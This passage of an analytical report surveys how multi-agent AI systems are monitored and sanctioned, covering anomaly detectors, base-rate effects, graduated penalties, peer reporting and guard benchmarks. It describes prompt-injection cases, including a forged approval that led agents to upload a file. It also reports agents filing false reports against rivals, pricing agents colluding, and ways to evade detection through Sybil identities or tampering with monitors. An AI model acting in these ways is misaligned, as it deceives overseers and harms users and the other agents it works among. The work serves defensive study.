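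Those percentages are AUROC values, which give the chance that a randomly chosen malicious agent scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Pan and colleagues trained the detector only on healthy conversations. It learned to place each reply close to the average of its own conversation and far from the average of an unrelated one, so it roughly treats an attack as a reply that goes off topic. This may make it weaker against attackers who stay on topic and argue for a wrong answer. Its lowest scores did come from such attacks on commonsense questions, but it scored 97% or more on similar attacks in school mathematics.

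Across 24 combinations of attack and network shape, the detector's AUROC ranged from 87.1% to 99.6%. The paper's text reports more than 90% throughout, but two of the 24 results are lower. BlindGuard, an earlier detector that also needs no examples of attacks, ranged from 56.0% to 94.2%. G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled attacks, did best.

A detector can rank every attacker as more suspicious than every normal agent and still leave some agents misbehaving. In a chain of agents that answered commonsense questions, 43.0% of agents behaved maliciously or wrongly after three rounds with no defence. XG-Guard reduced that to 21.7%, and G-Safeguard, which ranked the agents perfectly (an AUROC of 100%), reduced it to 19.7%. The measure includes ordinary mistakes, which removing an attacker does not prevent.

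XG-Guard also highlights the tokens that contributed most to a score. In one case it highlighted part of a request to find someone's personal details, which would help a person review the alarm, but it sometimes highlights punctuation too. In these tests it uses no threshold and always flags the three agents with the highest scores, so it would isolate three agents even if none were misbehaving.

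*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a whole run of an application instead of one agent. It logs when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model and every use of a tool. Two networks then compress and rebuild the log, much as GUARDIAN does with its graph. One works on performance figures such as duration and token counts, and the other on the meaning of what the agents wrote. A third network combines the two. For each application, the researchers generated more than 2,000 simulated healthy runs to train a detector, then chose its threshold using runs that included failures.

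Of the detectors in this section, LumiMAS has the most informative tests, because they included healthy runs and so produced a false-positive rate. On average the combined version caught 76.8% of faulty runs and flagged 26.7% of healthy ones. The averages conceal large differences:

| Fault | Faulty runs caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in web pages | 94.2% | 6.0% |
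| Instructions planted in the user's request | 84.2% | 23.8% |
| Biased answers | 65.4% | 32.6% |
| Hallucination | 64.6% | 11.6% |
| False records in an agent's database | 60.8% | 65.4% |

The planted web pages sent agents into loops, which show up in the log as extra time and steps. False records change what an agent writes but barely change how it works, and in those tests the combined detector flagged more healthy runs than faulty ones. The network that uses only meaning did much better, catching 71.2% of the faulty runs and flagging 28.2% of the healthy ones. For biased answers, asking GPT-4o to judge each agent's work was far more accurate than LumiMAS, but the fastest methods based on a language model took 8.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.057 seconds for LumiMAS.

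After an alarm, LumiMAS uses one language model to classify the fault and another to search the log for the first agent that went wrong. The classifier can also dismiss the alarm as harmless, which reduced false positives by about 60% on average.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines normal behaviour explicitly instead of learning it. Before the system starts, a language model reads the description of each agent and tool, then lists the expected behaviour and sequences of steps that an attack might follow. Security experts then correct and extend this list. He, Wu and colleagues decided against treating every unexpected sequence as an attack because this would cause too many false alarms.

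SentinelAgent builds a graph of agents and tools from live records. Code checks permissions, and ready-made judge models look for planted instructions and invented tool calls. If a sequence of steps matches a listed attack, SentinelAgent repeats the checks with a stricter setting. If the stricter checks also find nothing wrong, it refers the case to a person.

The evidence consists of two case studies. In an email assistant, one malicious email got an agent to forward a link to a harmful website, and another got it to reveal that the user was at dinner with his wife. Both emails took routes that legitimate emails also take, so SentinelAgent had to examine the content of the messages and the details of the tool calls to identify the attacks. In the second case, Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents, read a text file containing a false error message, a script and a forged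 conversation in which the user approved running it. The agents ran the script, which uploaded a settings file to an outside server. SentinelAgent detected these attacks, but He and colleagues give no error rates, so the studies show only that such detection is possible.

### Who collects and who judges

These detectors watch distributed systems, but none of them is itself distributed in any strong sense.

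| Detector | Who collects the data | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | One program that gathers every answer in each round | One network over the whole graph |
| XG-Guard | One program that gathers every reply in the conversation | One network, against the average of all agents |
| LumiMAS | A logging layer across the application | One set of networks over the whole log |
| SentinelAgent | Hooks throughout the system that report to one monitor | One overseer, with people for doubtful cases |

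GUARDIAN and XG-Guard are centralised because of how they score agents. XG-Guard needs every agent's replies to calculate how far one agent is from the average, and GUARDIAN rebuilds each node from its neighbours. Both detectors therefore need the whole graph in one place, although messages do not have to wait for them as they do for a boundary guard.

It also gathers information in one place. LumiMAS analyses what agents write while they reason, so in the marketplace its logs would include the lowest prices clients would accept.

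Designers can spread monitoring across many agents while leaving the decision to isolate an agent to one. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format in which agents report their state, mentions an architecture where a network of sentinel agents monitors messages and a coordinator isolates agents based on the sentinels' alerts. Despite the similar name, this differs from He and colleagues' single overseer. The protocol could also let a checking component mark an agent as under review, so that all the others learn of it.

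Any detector also depends on accurate records of which agent did what. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an attack on a common monitoring tool in which an intruder changes the rules for labelling measurements. A compromised agent's activity then appears under a trusted agent's name, so even a perfect detector would flag the wrong agent.

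### What one agent's traffic does not reveal

A fully distributed alternative would give each agent, or each small group, a monitor that uses only local traffic. This would keep data private and avoid a central judge. It works for misbehaviour that is visible in one agent's records, such as thirty cheap sales to the same buyer.

Nguyen and colleagues give a hypothetical example, with invented figures, in which separate monitors miss a problem. It comes from a catalogue of threats that they drafted with generative AI and had experts review. Three monitors cover a system of 45 agents. One monitor's figure is 13% where 12% is usual, and another's is 19% where 18% is usual, so neither would justify an alarm. The pooled data show that 18% of cases are being passed from agent to agent until they return to one that has already had them. These loops waste work but do not involve an attack.

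Nguyen and colleagues express the difference in z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from its usual level. The 13% has a z-score of 1.1, and the pooled figure has a z-score of 4.2. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a z-score above 1.1 would occur by chance about one time in seven, and one above 4.2 about once in 75,000 times.

Extra data alone would explain only part of this jump. If three independent monitors each had a z-score of 1.1, combining the scores in the standard way would give 3 × 1.1 / √3, or about 1.9. The rest has to come from a pattern that exists only in the joined data, such as a loop that passes through all three groups but looks like an ordinary hand-off in each one.

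In the marketplace, one agent might sell coffee to a second, which sells it to a third, which sells it back to the first, all to create the appearance of demand. Each agent's own monitor records only one purchase and one sale at normal prices, so detecting the circular trade requires all three records.

The coffee trade example is invented, so it cannot show how common such patterns are. The experiment by Patil and colleagues, in which defenders shared their query records, is better evidence that pooling helps. In principle, monitors could pool information without a central judge by exchanging summaries, but the summaries must preserve the links between agents. Daily totals of purchases and sales would hide the circle in the coffee trade just as separate records do.

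### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a good detector watches the marketplace's 10,000 daily messages. It catches 95% of violations and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the day's ten violations, it flags 9.5 on average. Of the 9,990 harmless messages, it flags 99.9. The share of alarms that are right is

9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. Ten of every eleven alarms accuse an innocent agent, even though the detector is right about 99% of all messages.

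Mistaking the 95% for the chance that an alarm is right is known as the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare violations are to begin with. Stefan Axelsson applied the point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), where he argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be. The marketplace figures bear this out. A detector that caught all ten violations would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing the false-positive rate has a much larger effect:

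| False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 90% |

Published tests can make alarms look more reliable than they would be where faults are rare. Half of the runs in the LumiMAS tests were faulty, and 75% of alarms were correct. If only one run in a thousand were faulty, the same error rates would produce about eight true alarms and 2,700 false ones in every 10,000 runs, so roughly one alarm in 350 would be correct. An operator would then raise the alarm threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more faults. The same calculation isn't possible for GUARDIAN and XG-Guard, because neither paper reports how often its detector flags an agent in a system without an attacker.

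Alarms are more often right when the detector judges larger units, such as an agent's whole day. Suppose the day's ten violations come from two of the 100 agents, and the detector gives one verdict per agent at the end of the day with the same error rates. On average, it then raises 1.9 true alarms and about one false one, so about two thirds of its alarms are right. However, a thief could trade all day before the verdict.

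A second check on each alarm also helps, as in SentinelAgent and LumiMAS. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 109 alarms, about nine true ones and one false one would remain, assuming the two detectors make mistakes independently. If both tend to flag unusual but harmless sales pitches, the second check would not remove those false alarms.

### What an error rate promises

The quota check at the gateway refuses an agent's 201st message every time. Over many violations like those in the test, a detector with a 95% detection rate flags about nineteen in twenty, but it could miss any particular one, including the message that empties a client's warehouse.

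The rate also holds only while the system resembles the one tested. Solomon and colleagues found that replacing a tool in an application made retraining necessary, but rewording a task with a similar meaning usually did not. Pan and colleagues warn that model suppliers may update their models without notice, which may make the detector unstable. The agents' writing style would then shift and the error rates from the test would no longer apply, even though nobody in the marketplace had changed anything.

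Timing also limits anomaly detection. In a debate, a detector can remove an agent between rounds, before the others use its answer. The marketplace has no rounds, so even LumiMAS, which produces a result in a fraction of a second, would evaluate actions only after they were logged.

The company could hold every message until the detector has checked it. The detector would then be a boundary guard with a statistical check, and it could stop the one-dollar sale that the coded rules allow. But each false alarm would block a harmless message.

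## What do graduated sanctions do, and do they work on AI agents?

The marketplace's penalties, which rise from a warning to exclusion, are an example of graduated sanctions. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had long shared a pasture, a forest or an irrigation system, including the Swiss village of Törbel, the irrigators of Valencia and the zanjera communities of the Philippines. She drew eight principles from what the lasting ones had in common, and graduated sanctions are the fifth.

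### Why mild penalties worked for irrigators

In the communities Ostrom studied, the penalty depended on the seriousness and context of the offence. A farmer who took water out of turn once could expect a mild penalty. Mild penalties worked there because other conditions also held. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) restates Ostrom's eight principles, beginning with clear boundaries, which means that everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it. A farmer whom the village excludes cannot return the next day under a new identity.

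Monitoring also took little effort and was hard to avoid. Under a rotation system, the farmer waiting for water has a strong reason to notice when the farmer before him runs over time. Rosano writes in published notes on the book that farmers therefore monitored each other as a by-product of using their own turns fully, and that users who caught an offender gained status. Where a community employed guards, users watched the guards as well as each other, so one missed violation did not cause the rules to collapse. People in such communities tend to follow burdensome rules as long as they believe most others do, and even a small fine confirms that somebody is paying attention.

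The marketplace meets some of these conditions. The company registers every agent's key, which makes clear who belongs to the marketplace, and a monitor beside each agent makes watching easy. But the monitors themselves lose nothing when an agent breaks the rules.

Ostrom also found that the users helped to write the rules, and agents may be poor at this. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that language-model agents agreed on by discussion with rules that an outside optimiser evolved. The setting was a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a common pot. One evolved rule told each player to spend a token punishing anyone who had paid in less than 10 in the previous round. One group of deliberating agents instead set a minimum contribution and declared that shortfalls would be deducted automatically, although nothing in the simulation deducted them. The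 paper concludes that a self-governing group is reluctant to adopt sanctions against its own members. If that holds outside such games, the operator will have to write the penalties.

### A ladder for agents

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives a simple formal version of Ostrom's fifth principle. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and a counter, *k*, tracks each player's past defections. A player who defects receives an extra penalty of *λk*, where *λ* sets how steeply penalties rise. If defecting takes two years off a player's jail sentence and *λ* is one year, defecting leaves the player worse off once the counter reaches three. The counter can also fall over time, which forgives early mistakes. For the penalties to deter defection, someone has to keep the count and the player has to consider it when choosing.

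Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, designs a fuller ladder of sanctions for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base by proposing entries and voting on each other's proposals. The sanctions for violations are, in order, a warning, a limit on how often the agent may contribute, the loss of privileges such as reviewing, and a ban. Abuse of the system counts for more than a bad entry. Only recent violations count, so occasional errors should not add up to a ban. Agents and their operators can look up their current standing, and at the higher steps the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent.

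Johnson treats broken agents separately from hostile ones. An agent that submits duplicates or votes at random probably has a software fault, while one whose errors consistently favour bad entries is more likely to be hostile. The protocol quarantines a broken agent by giving its votes less weight and placing its contributions in a low-priority queue. Sanctions escalate only if the operator fails to repair the agent in time. An attacker would therefore gain from making its violations look random.

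The simulation provides no evidence about the ladder itself. Johnson ran 100 scripted agents, some malicious and some broken, for 500 rounds, 30 times in each of two conditions. No agent committed enough violations within the 50-round window to receive even a warning, and switching sanctions off changed nothing. The paper reports sanction false-positive rates of 3.3% and 6.8%, but the rates are the same without sanctions, so they do not measure how often the ladder sanctions innocent agents.

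Johnson suggests that the thresholds may have been too lenient, or that reputation weighting may already have reduced the offenders' influence. This weighting made an agent's vote count for more if its past votes had matched the final decisions. Without it, the share of accepted entries that were good fell from 82.6% to 79.4%, and from 80.7% to 73.8% when more of the agents were hostile. Losing influence is a mild penalty, and it worked even though the agents were scripted and could not be deterred.

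### Deterrence and containment

A sanction can deter, by making a violation a bad choice, or contain, by making further violations impossible or slower. Deterrence needs an agent that weighs consequences. Suppose a violation gains the agent *g*, and a penalty *s* follows with probability *p*. A self-interested agent that cares only about its average gain holds back if

*ps* > *g*

At *p* = 0.3, the penalty must exceed 3.3*g*, so a trader that can make 100 dollars by fixing a price must face a penalty of more than 333 dollars.

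Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence because agents can no longer count on avoiding the penalty by obeying the rule. If an agent that obeys the rule receives the penalty with probability *q*, the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *q*)*s* > *g*. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 5*g*. If agents that obey the rule are as likely to be penalized as agents that break it, no penalty is large enough to deter.

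The penalty *s* also has a ceiling, because an agent that can abandon its identity and register a new one at cost *c* will do so whenever the penalty is larger than *c*. The agent therefore never loses more than *c*, and deterrence requires *pc* > *g*. If a new trading key costs 50 dollars, the expected loss is at most 15 dollars, however large the fine, and a 100-dollar gain remains attractive. The cost *c* includes losing anything a newcomer lacks, such as a good record, so probation and deposits both raise it. Johnson gives newcomers the lowest voting weight and no right to review. But an adversary can use a program to start thousands of agents, and Johnson acknowledges that enough newcomers together could outvote the trusted agents.

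Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that such attacks are always possible without a logically centralised authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate them completely, and that in practice someone has to check by hand that each applicant receives just one identity. So even if monitoring and penalties are fully distributed, they need a central register of identities to deter anyone.

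Many agents also keep no memory between sessions, so a warning has no effect on an agent's next session unless its harness puts the warning into its instructions. A gateway can still block the agent by refusing its key, whether or not the agent knows why. The prospect of losing business can also deter the agent's operator, who does remember past sanctions.

The evidence for deterrence is stronger for agents that learn from rewards. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high together. Chica and colleagues then added a penalty to the learning rule whenever a program's price exceeded the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion dropped to almost nothing. Whoever trains the agents can add such a penalty,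 but the company that runs the marketplace can add one only for its own agents, and only if they keep learning while they trade.

### How many violations a ladder allows

Suppose the marketplace's ladder has four steps, the fourth alarm brings exclusion, and the detector catches 30% of violations. An offender then commits on average 4 / 0.3, or about 13, violations before exclusion, and about one offender in nine is still trading after 20 violations. If each violation is a sale of forty sacks of coffee at one dollar a sack instead of 210, 13 violations cost the client almost 109,000 dollars.

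Excluding agents at the first alarm would reduce the average to 3.3 violations, but it would also exclude many honest agents, since violations are rare and most alarms are false. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest agent that sends 100 messages a day has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm that day. If two of the 100 agents are offenders, the results on the first day are:

| Rule | Violations per offender before exclusion | Honest agents excluded on day one, at a 1% false-positive rate | The same, at 0.1% |
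|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion at the first alarm | 3.3 | 62 of 98 | 9 of 98 |
| Exclusion at the fourth alarm | 13.3 | about 2 of 98 | almost none |

These figures assume that false alarms fall on honest agents at random. An honest agent with an unusual writing style would be falsely flagged more often and reach heavier sanctions sooner.

The ladder also only postpones the problem if alarms never expire. At the 1% rate, an honest agent collects one false alarm a day on average and reaches the fourth after about four days. Letting alarms expire after a day helps honest agents, but it also helps an offender who spreads out its violations. The company could instead count only alarms that a second, independent check confirms. If that check had the same error rates as the first, an honest agent would get one confirmed false alarm every 100 days on average. But the check would also confirm only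 30% of true alarms, so only 9% of violations would count, and an offender would commit about 44 before exclusion.

A ladder should therefore handle only violations that the system can tolerate a dozen times or more. Badly described goods and persistent sales messages qualify, because each does little harm and the company can correct it afterwards. A leaked lowest price does not, because the company cannot take the information back from the buyer, and neither does an order that empties a warehouse or deletes a database. A ladder is also unsuitable for any violation that earns the offender more than *pc*, since the offender can take the profit and return under a new name.

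Self-spreading messages are also too dangerous to leave to a ladder of sanctions. Each newly infected agent has a clean record and starts at the bottom step, so the infection can keep spreading while the company is still issuing first warnings. Tampering with the monitors or the violation record would disable the ladder. The company can impose the heaviest penalty for a serious first offence, but only after the act. For violations like these, the company needs a boundary guard that blocks the action beforehand. Where code cannot recognise the violation, the company can require a person's approval or give the agent no means of carrying it out.

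### When agents report each other

Ostrom's irrigators monitored each other, and a marketplace could have its agents do the same. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulations. Marketing agents competed for votes on social media, chatbots competed in pairs for users' preferences, and fishing agents shared a lake whose fish could run out. All agents received written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report others for breaking them. The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

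Half of the agents in each run were bad. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of them by further training a language model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They produced others with instructions ranging from winning at all costs to explicitly using reports as a weapon.

The simplest rule removed every agent that anyone reported. In the social media and chatbot settings, the agents with the bad training filed many false reports against rivals, although nobody had trained or told them to. The rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Obeying the norms therefore offered little protection, so a self-interested agent would have had little reason to follow them.

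At the lake, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the fact that overfishing by others reduces an agent's own catch, so the agent benefits from reporting the real offender. The farmer waiting for water is in much the same position. On social media, an agent benefits from removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor broke a norm. The marketplace's coffee traders are closer to the social media case. Self-interest did not always keep reports at the lake honest. When bad agents were instructed to win aggressively, they filed so many false reports there that most agents were gone within three rounds.

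Ye and Steinhardt then compared four ways of handling reports more carefully. Under Checked, a small language model examines each report before anyone is removed. Backfire adds a penalty for false reporting: if the model rejects a report, the reporter is removed instead. RepVote gives each agent a reputation as a witness,

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

where *v* is the number of its reports that the model has confirmed and *f* the number it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. The model examines an accused agent only when the reputations behind the reports against it add up to at least 2/3, so an unreliable witness cannot trigger a check alone with a single report.

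An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. EscRepVote therefore penalizes each false report more than the last. The first counts as three rejections, the second as six and the third as nine. A new agent's reputation falls to 1/3 after one false report and 1/6 after two. By Ye and Steinhardt's formulas, an agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones under RepVote and keep its starting reputation, but only nine under EscRepVote.

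They scored each rule by how well it removed bad agents while keeping good ones. A score of 1 is what random removal would achieve, and higher is better. The table gives the scores for agents with bad training and for agents with instructions to win aggressively:

| Rule | Social media, bad training | Chatbots, bad training | Fishing, bad training | Social media, aggressive | Chatbots, aggressive | Fishing, aggressive |
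|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 3.38 | 5.07 | 1.24 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 1.73 | 3.87 | 1.62 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 3.26 | 3.35 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 3.25 | 3.93 | 1.91 |

Backfire did worse than random removal among the badly trained chatbots because it punished good agents for honest mistakes. It did best in several of the six settings that the table leaves out, where the bad agents' instructions hinted at or ordered abuse of the reports. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and needed fewer checks than Checked in eight of them. Small differences in these scores may mean little. In a further test with fewer runs, EscRepVote's score for aggressive chatbots went from 4.43 to 3.13, then 6.61, then 3.64 as Ye and Steinhardt made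 the penalty for false reports steeper.

EscRepVote escalates sanctions only for false witnesses. It removes an agent that breaks a norm as soon as the model confirms a report, and Ye and Steinhardt leave suspensions and reduced activity to future work. Their scores measure containment, meaning which agents were removed, and not whether the threat of removal led any agent to break fewer norms.

### What penalties cost

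Milder penalties do appear in Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated small economies in which honest, opportunistic, deceptive and adversarial agents propose deals to each other. The simulation gives each deal a probability of being beneficial. Toxicity is the average probability that an accepted deal is harmful, and welfare is a measure of the agents' combined payoffs. Aiersilan and Savitt varied one measure at a time:

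| Measure | Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on each deal | From none to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136.2 to 72.4 |
| Random audits with fines | From none to half of all deals | 0.299 to 0.300 | 111.9 to 106.7 |
| Fading of past reputation | From none to 30% per period | 0.292 to 0.303 | 117.7 to 108.2 |
| Charge for expected harm | From none to the full amount | 0.315 throughout | 262.1 to −67.5 |
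| Temporary freeze of toxic agents | Threshold lowered from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147.0 to 108.5 |
| Temporary freeze of toxic agents | Threshold lowered from 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 to 0.335 | 108.5 to 38.2 |

Only the freeze reduced toxicity, by about 8%, but it also reduced welfare by 26%. Lowering the threshold further made both toxicity and welfare worse. An average deal has a toxicity of about 0.3, so a threshold of 0.20 probably froze many ordinary agents as well.

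The other measures failed because most of the agents followed fixed scripts and could not change their behaviour in response to a fine. The simulation therefore cannot show whether fines would deter agents that can adapt. When agents were charged for harm, welfare fell linearly, by about 33 points for every tenth of the harm charged, but toxicity did not change because the agents made the same deals and paid more for them. A freeze could still work because it removes an agent from trading whether or not the agent responds.

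When Aiersilan and Savitt combined the full charge with a deal-acceptance rule that adapted over time, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare recovered strongly. This suggests that charges can help when something in the system responds to them. Their tests with language models were small and mainly showed that the same scoring could be applied to them.

They also report that strict governance left toxicity at 0.300, the same as with no governance, and reduced welfare by 40%. That comparison is weaker evidence than the table because the strict version also had more bad agents and different payoffs. In another scenario, where four of the eight agents were adversarial, trading stopped after the early periods because the safety measures had locked agents out. Sanctions can therefore shut down the market they are meant to protect, even if each penalty follows the rules.

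### Finding the right agent to punish

Idowu and colleagues list several kinds of sanction for AI agents, including lower rewards, the loss of tools or communication channels, and exclusion from valuable deals. All of these require an identifiable culprit, but collusion may have none, for example when twenty coffee agents gradually raise their prices by following one another. Idowu and colleagues note that investigators can trace a human cartel to particular people but can hardly determine which training episode or part of a network produced collusion. Penalising the agents' operators instead may punish companies for behaviour they did not program.

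Identity is a problem even without a deliberate Sybil attack. A developer whose Model A has a bad record can change one per cent of its parameters and deploy it as Model A.1. Idowu and colleagues point out that there is no accepted standard for when a modified agent counts as a new one. The marketplace could attach the record to the operator instead, so that a new version inherits it, but one faulty agent would then damage the standing of all the operator's other agents.

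Harsh penalties can also discourage behaviour that the operator wants. Two coffee agents sharing a lorry to cut their clients' costs exchange messages about quantities, dates and destinations, much as two agents dividing up a market would. If the detector often mistakes shared deliveries for collusion and the penalty is exclusion, an agent that responds to penalties will stop arranging them. Idowu and colleagues see no general rule that separates useful coordination from collusion, because the distinction depends on the market.

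## How do the designs compare when they are tested?

The detector tests described above include no central guard, and He and Yu tested their gateway without a language model, so these results cannot be used to rank the two designs. A fair comparison would run a central guard and a distributed anomaly detector on the same agents against the same attacks, and record what each one stopped, what it wrongly flagged and how long it took.

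Many systems mix central and distributed designs. *TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate monitor for each of 20 risks, but all the monitors rely on one central judging mechanism and share one store of alerts.

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* comes close to a direct comparison. It tests a system called GAAT against a central gateway and against separate checks at each agent, using the same violations for each. However, GAAT mostly applies written rules to records from the whole system, and it learns what is normal only to detect missing records. The test therefore compares system-wide monitoring, more than anomaly detection, with a gateway.

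### A gateway against system-wide records

Each of GAAT's signed records lists the kind of data an action involved, the jurisdiction whose rules apply and the agents that have already handled the data. GAAT's five levels of response are allow, alert, flag, redirect and quarantine. Quarantine removes the agent from the message stream, cancels its access to tools and blocks its network connections.

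A compromised agent might stop producing records. To detect this, GAAT uses a statistical model trained on 8,000 normal runs. For example, an order agent normally validates and routes an order before confirming it, so a confirmation without records of those steps is suspicious. The model detected 92.3% of omissions. An earlier version that only counted records detected 71%, because many uncompromised agents also send records in irregular bursts.

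The level of the response depends on the agent's record:

level = min(4, starting level + violations on record ÷ *k*, rounded down)

Allow is level 0 and quarantine is level 4. If *k* is 2 and a violation starts at alert, which is level 1, the agent reaches quarantine once it has six violations on record. A circuit breaker sends an agent with more than 3*k* violations within a quarter of the time window straight to quarantine, and only a person can then release the agent. In this example, the agent is already in quarantine by then, so the breaker mainly keeps it there. Without the breaker, the level could fall again as old violations drop out of the window. In 10,000 simulations, the level settled in 97.37% of runs without the breaker and 99.91% with it.

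The live test used five agents that processed orders for an online shop and handled the personal data of EU citizens. Each of the ten runs had 500 operations, among which the developers injected 25 violations, such as sending data out of the EU or using it without consent.

| System | Violations prevented | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard without automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% | 15.2 s |
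| Cedar, a general authorisation tool | 76.8% | 2.5% | 112 ms |
| Separate checks at each agent | 78.8% | 4.2% | 45 ms |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% | 340 ms |
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% | 127 ms |

The delays for the gateway and GAAT are measured until the system acts on the violation, while the other delays are measured only until the system detects it. Of the 250 injected violations, GAAT missed about 4, the gateway about 27 and the separate checks 53.

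The paper gives an example of what the separate checks miss. An order agent passes an EU customer's data to a shipping agent, which the rules allow. The shipping agent then passes the data to an analytics agent in the United States. The check at that second step finds nothing wrong because it has no information about where the data came from, whereas GAAT's record covers the whole route.

The gateway did not have these records of origin because the developers treated them as part of their own design, but a gateway could use them too. When the developers removed the added context from GAAT's records, 12.4% of violations escaped, close to the gateway's 10.6%. This suggests that GAAT's lead comes mostly from better information and less from where it applies the rules. Placement did affect speed, since a fully centralized version of GAAT took 340 ms, the same as the gateway.

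The gateway holds each operation until it has reached a decision, which is a further advantage that the percentages don't show. GAAT has to act before the operation finishes. In a separate 48-hour trial, about 40% of GAAT's failures were near misses, in which its response came within 2 ms of the operation's end.

Several of these figures may be unreliable. The developers built the competing systems themselves, mostly with default settings. The dashboard could not block anything automatically and took 15 seconds to detect a violation, yet the paper reports that it prevented 27.1% of violations and does not explain how. GAAT's false-positive rate is 0.9% in one table and 0.14% in another with the same share of violations. Its median delay with five agents is 127 ms in one place and 62 ms in another.

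The paper also reports that GAAT prevented 99.7% of violations in the 48-hour trial. But the 37 violations that escaped are 0.3% of all 12,000 recorded runs, including any without a violation. If 5% of the runs contained a violation, GAAT would have prevented about 94% of violations. All the injected violations followed known patterns, and the developers acknowledge they do not know how GAAT would perform against an attacker who adapts.

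### What code and models each catch

*MAS-Guard*, from Oracle, gives better evidence on which kinds of check stop which attacks. The system works at two levels. Inside each agent whose software permits it, three model-based checks look for manipulation in the user's request, planted instructions in a tool's reply, and actions the user did not ask for. The first two block what they find, and the third asks the user to confirm the action.

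At the system level, code checks the route, the message format and each agent's declared capabilities. A model then compares the content with a charter, a written description of what each agent is for and what it may send or receive. Checks can also send feedback that lets the agent correct itself. If checks disagree, the strictest response applies.

The developers used 6,615 attacks from six benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks involve several agents:

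- ACIArena spreads injected instructions among agents that write code or solve mathematics problems.
- TAMAS includes agents that collude or impersonate others.
- AgentLeak tries to extract private data from medical, financial, legal and corporate workflows.
- OmniLeak, which the developers reconstructed from a published description, tries to steal database records through an orchestrator.

The other two test a single agent. OverThink hides puzzles in documents to waste the agent's reasoning, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) tries to make the agent call a malicious tool. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agents' model, the attack success rates were:

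| Benchmark | No guard | Code only | Local checks only | Charter content checks only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 24.0% | 22.3% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| TAMAS | 7.6% | 7.3% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| AgentLeak | 23.1% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| OmniLeak | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| OverThink | 34.5% | 33.4% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| ASB | 44.6% | 44.7% | 15.0% | 36.6% | 13.2% |
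| Overall | 27.1% | 26.4% | 7.8% | 21.7% | 4.8% |

In the four multi-agent benchmarks, checking content against each agent's role reduced successful attacks the most. The attack success rate was about 14.0% without a guard, 10.8% with local checks, 5.5% with charter content checks and 5.0% with everything. Local checks seem to account for most of the reduction in the overall rate, but that rate counts every attack equally, and more than half of the attacks come from the two single-agent benchmarks.

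In one TAMAS attack, for example, an attacker who claimed to be a director of e-learning turned a request for one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The local checks allowed it. The coded checks also allowed it because the format was valid and the agent had the necessary capability. The charter check blocked it because nobody had authorised the wider request.

The developers explain the small effect of code in a similar way. Many of the attacks use permitted routes, valid formats and available tools, so they break no rule that the code enforces. Rules about routes between agents also have little to check in the two single-agent benchmarks. For OverThink, the developers installed no charter checks, and for ASB they switched off the capability check.

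The 26.4% is therefore weak evidence about how reliably code enforces an explicit rule, because the benchmarks contain few attacks that break one. In one ACIArena attack that did, the attacker tried to direct an agent's code towards a remote reporting service, and the coded check blocked the message because it contained a web address.

MAS-Guard also reduced the attack success rate with the other two models, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. Grok-4.3 remained more vulnerable on ACIArena, where 26.6% of attacks still succeeded.

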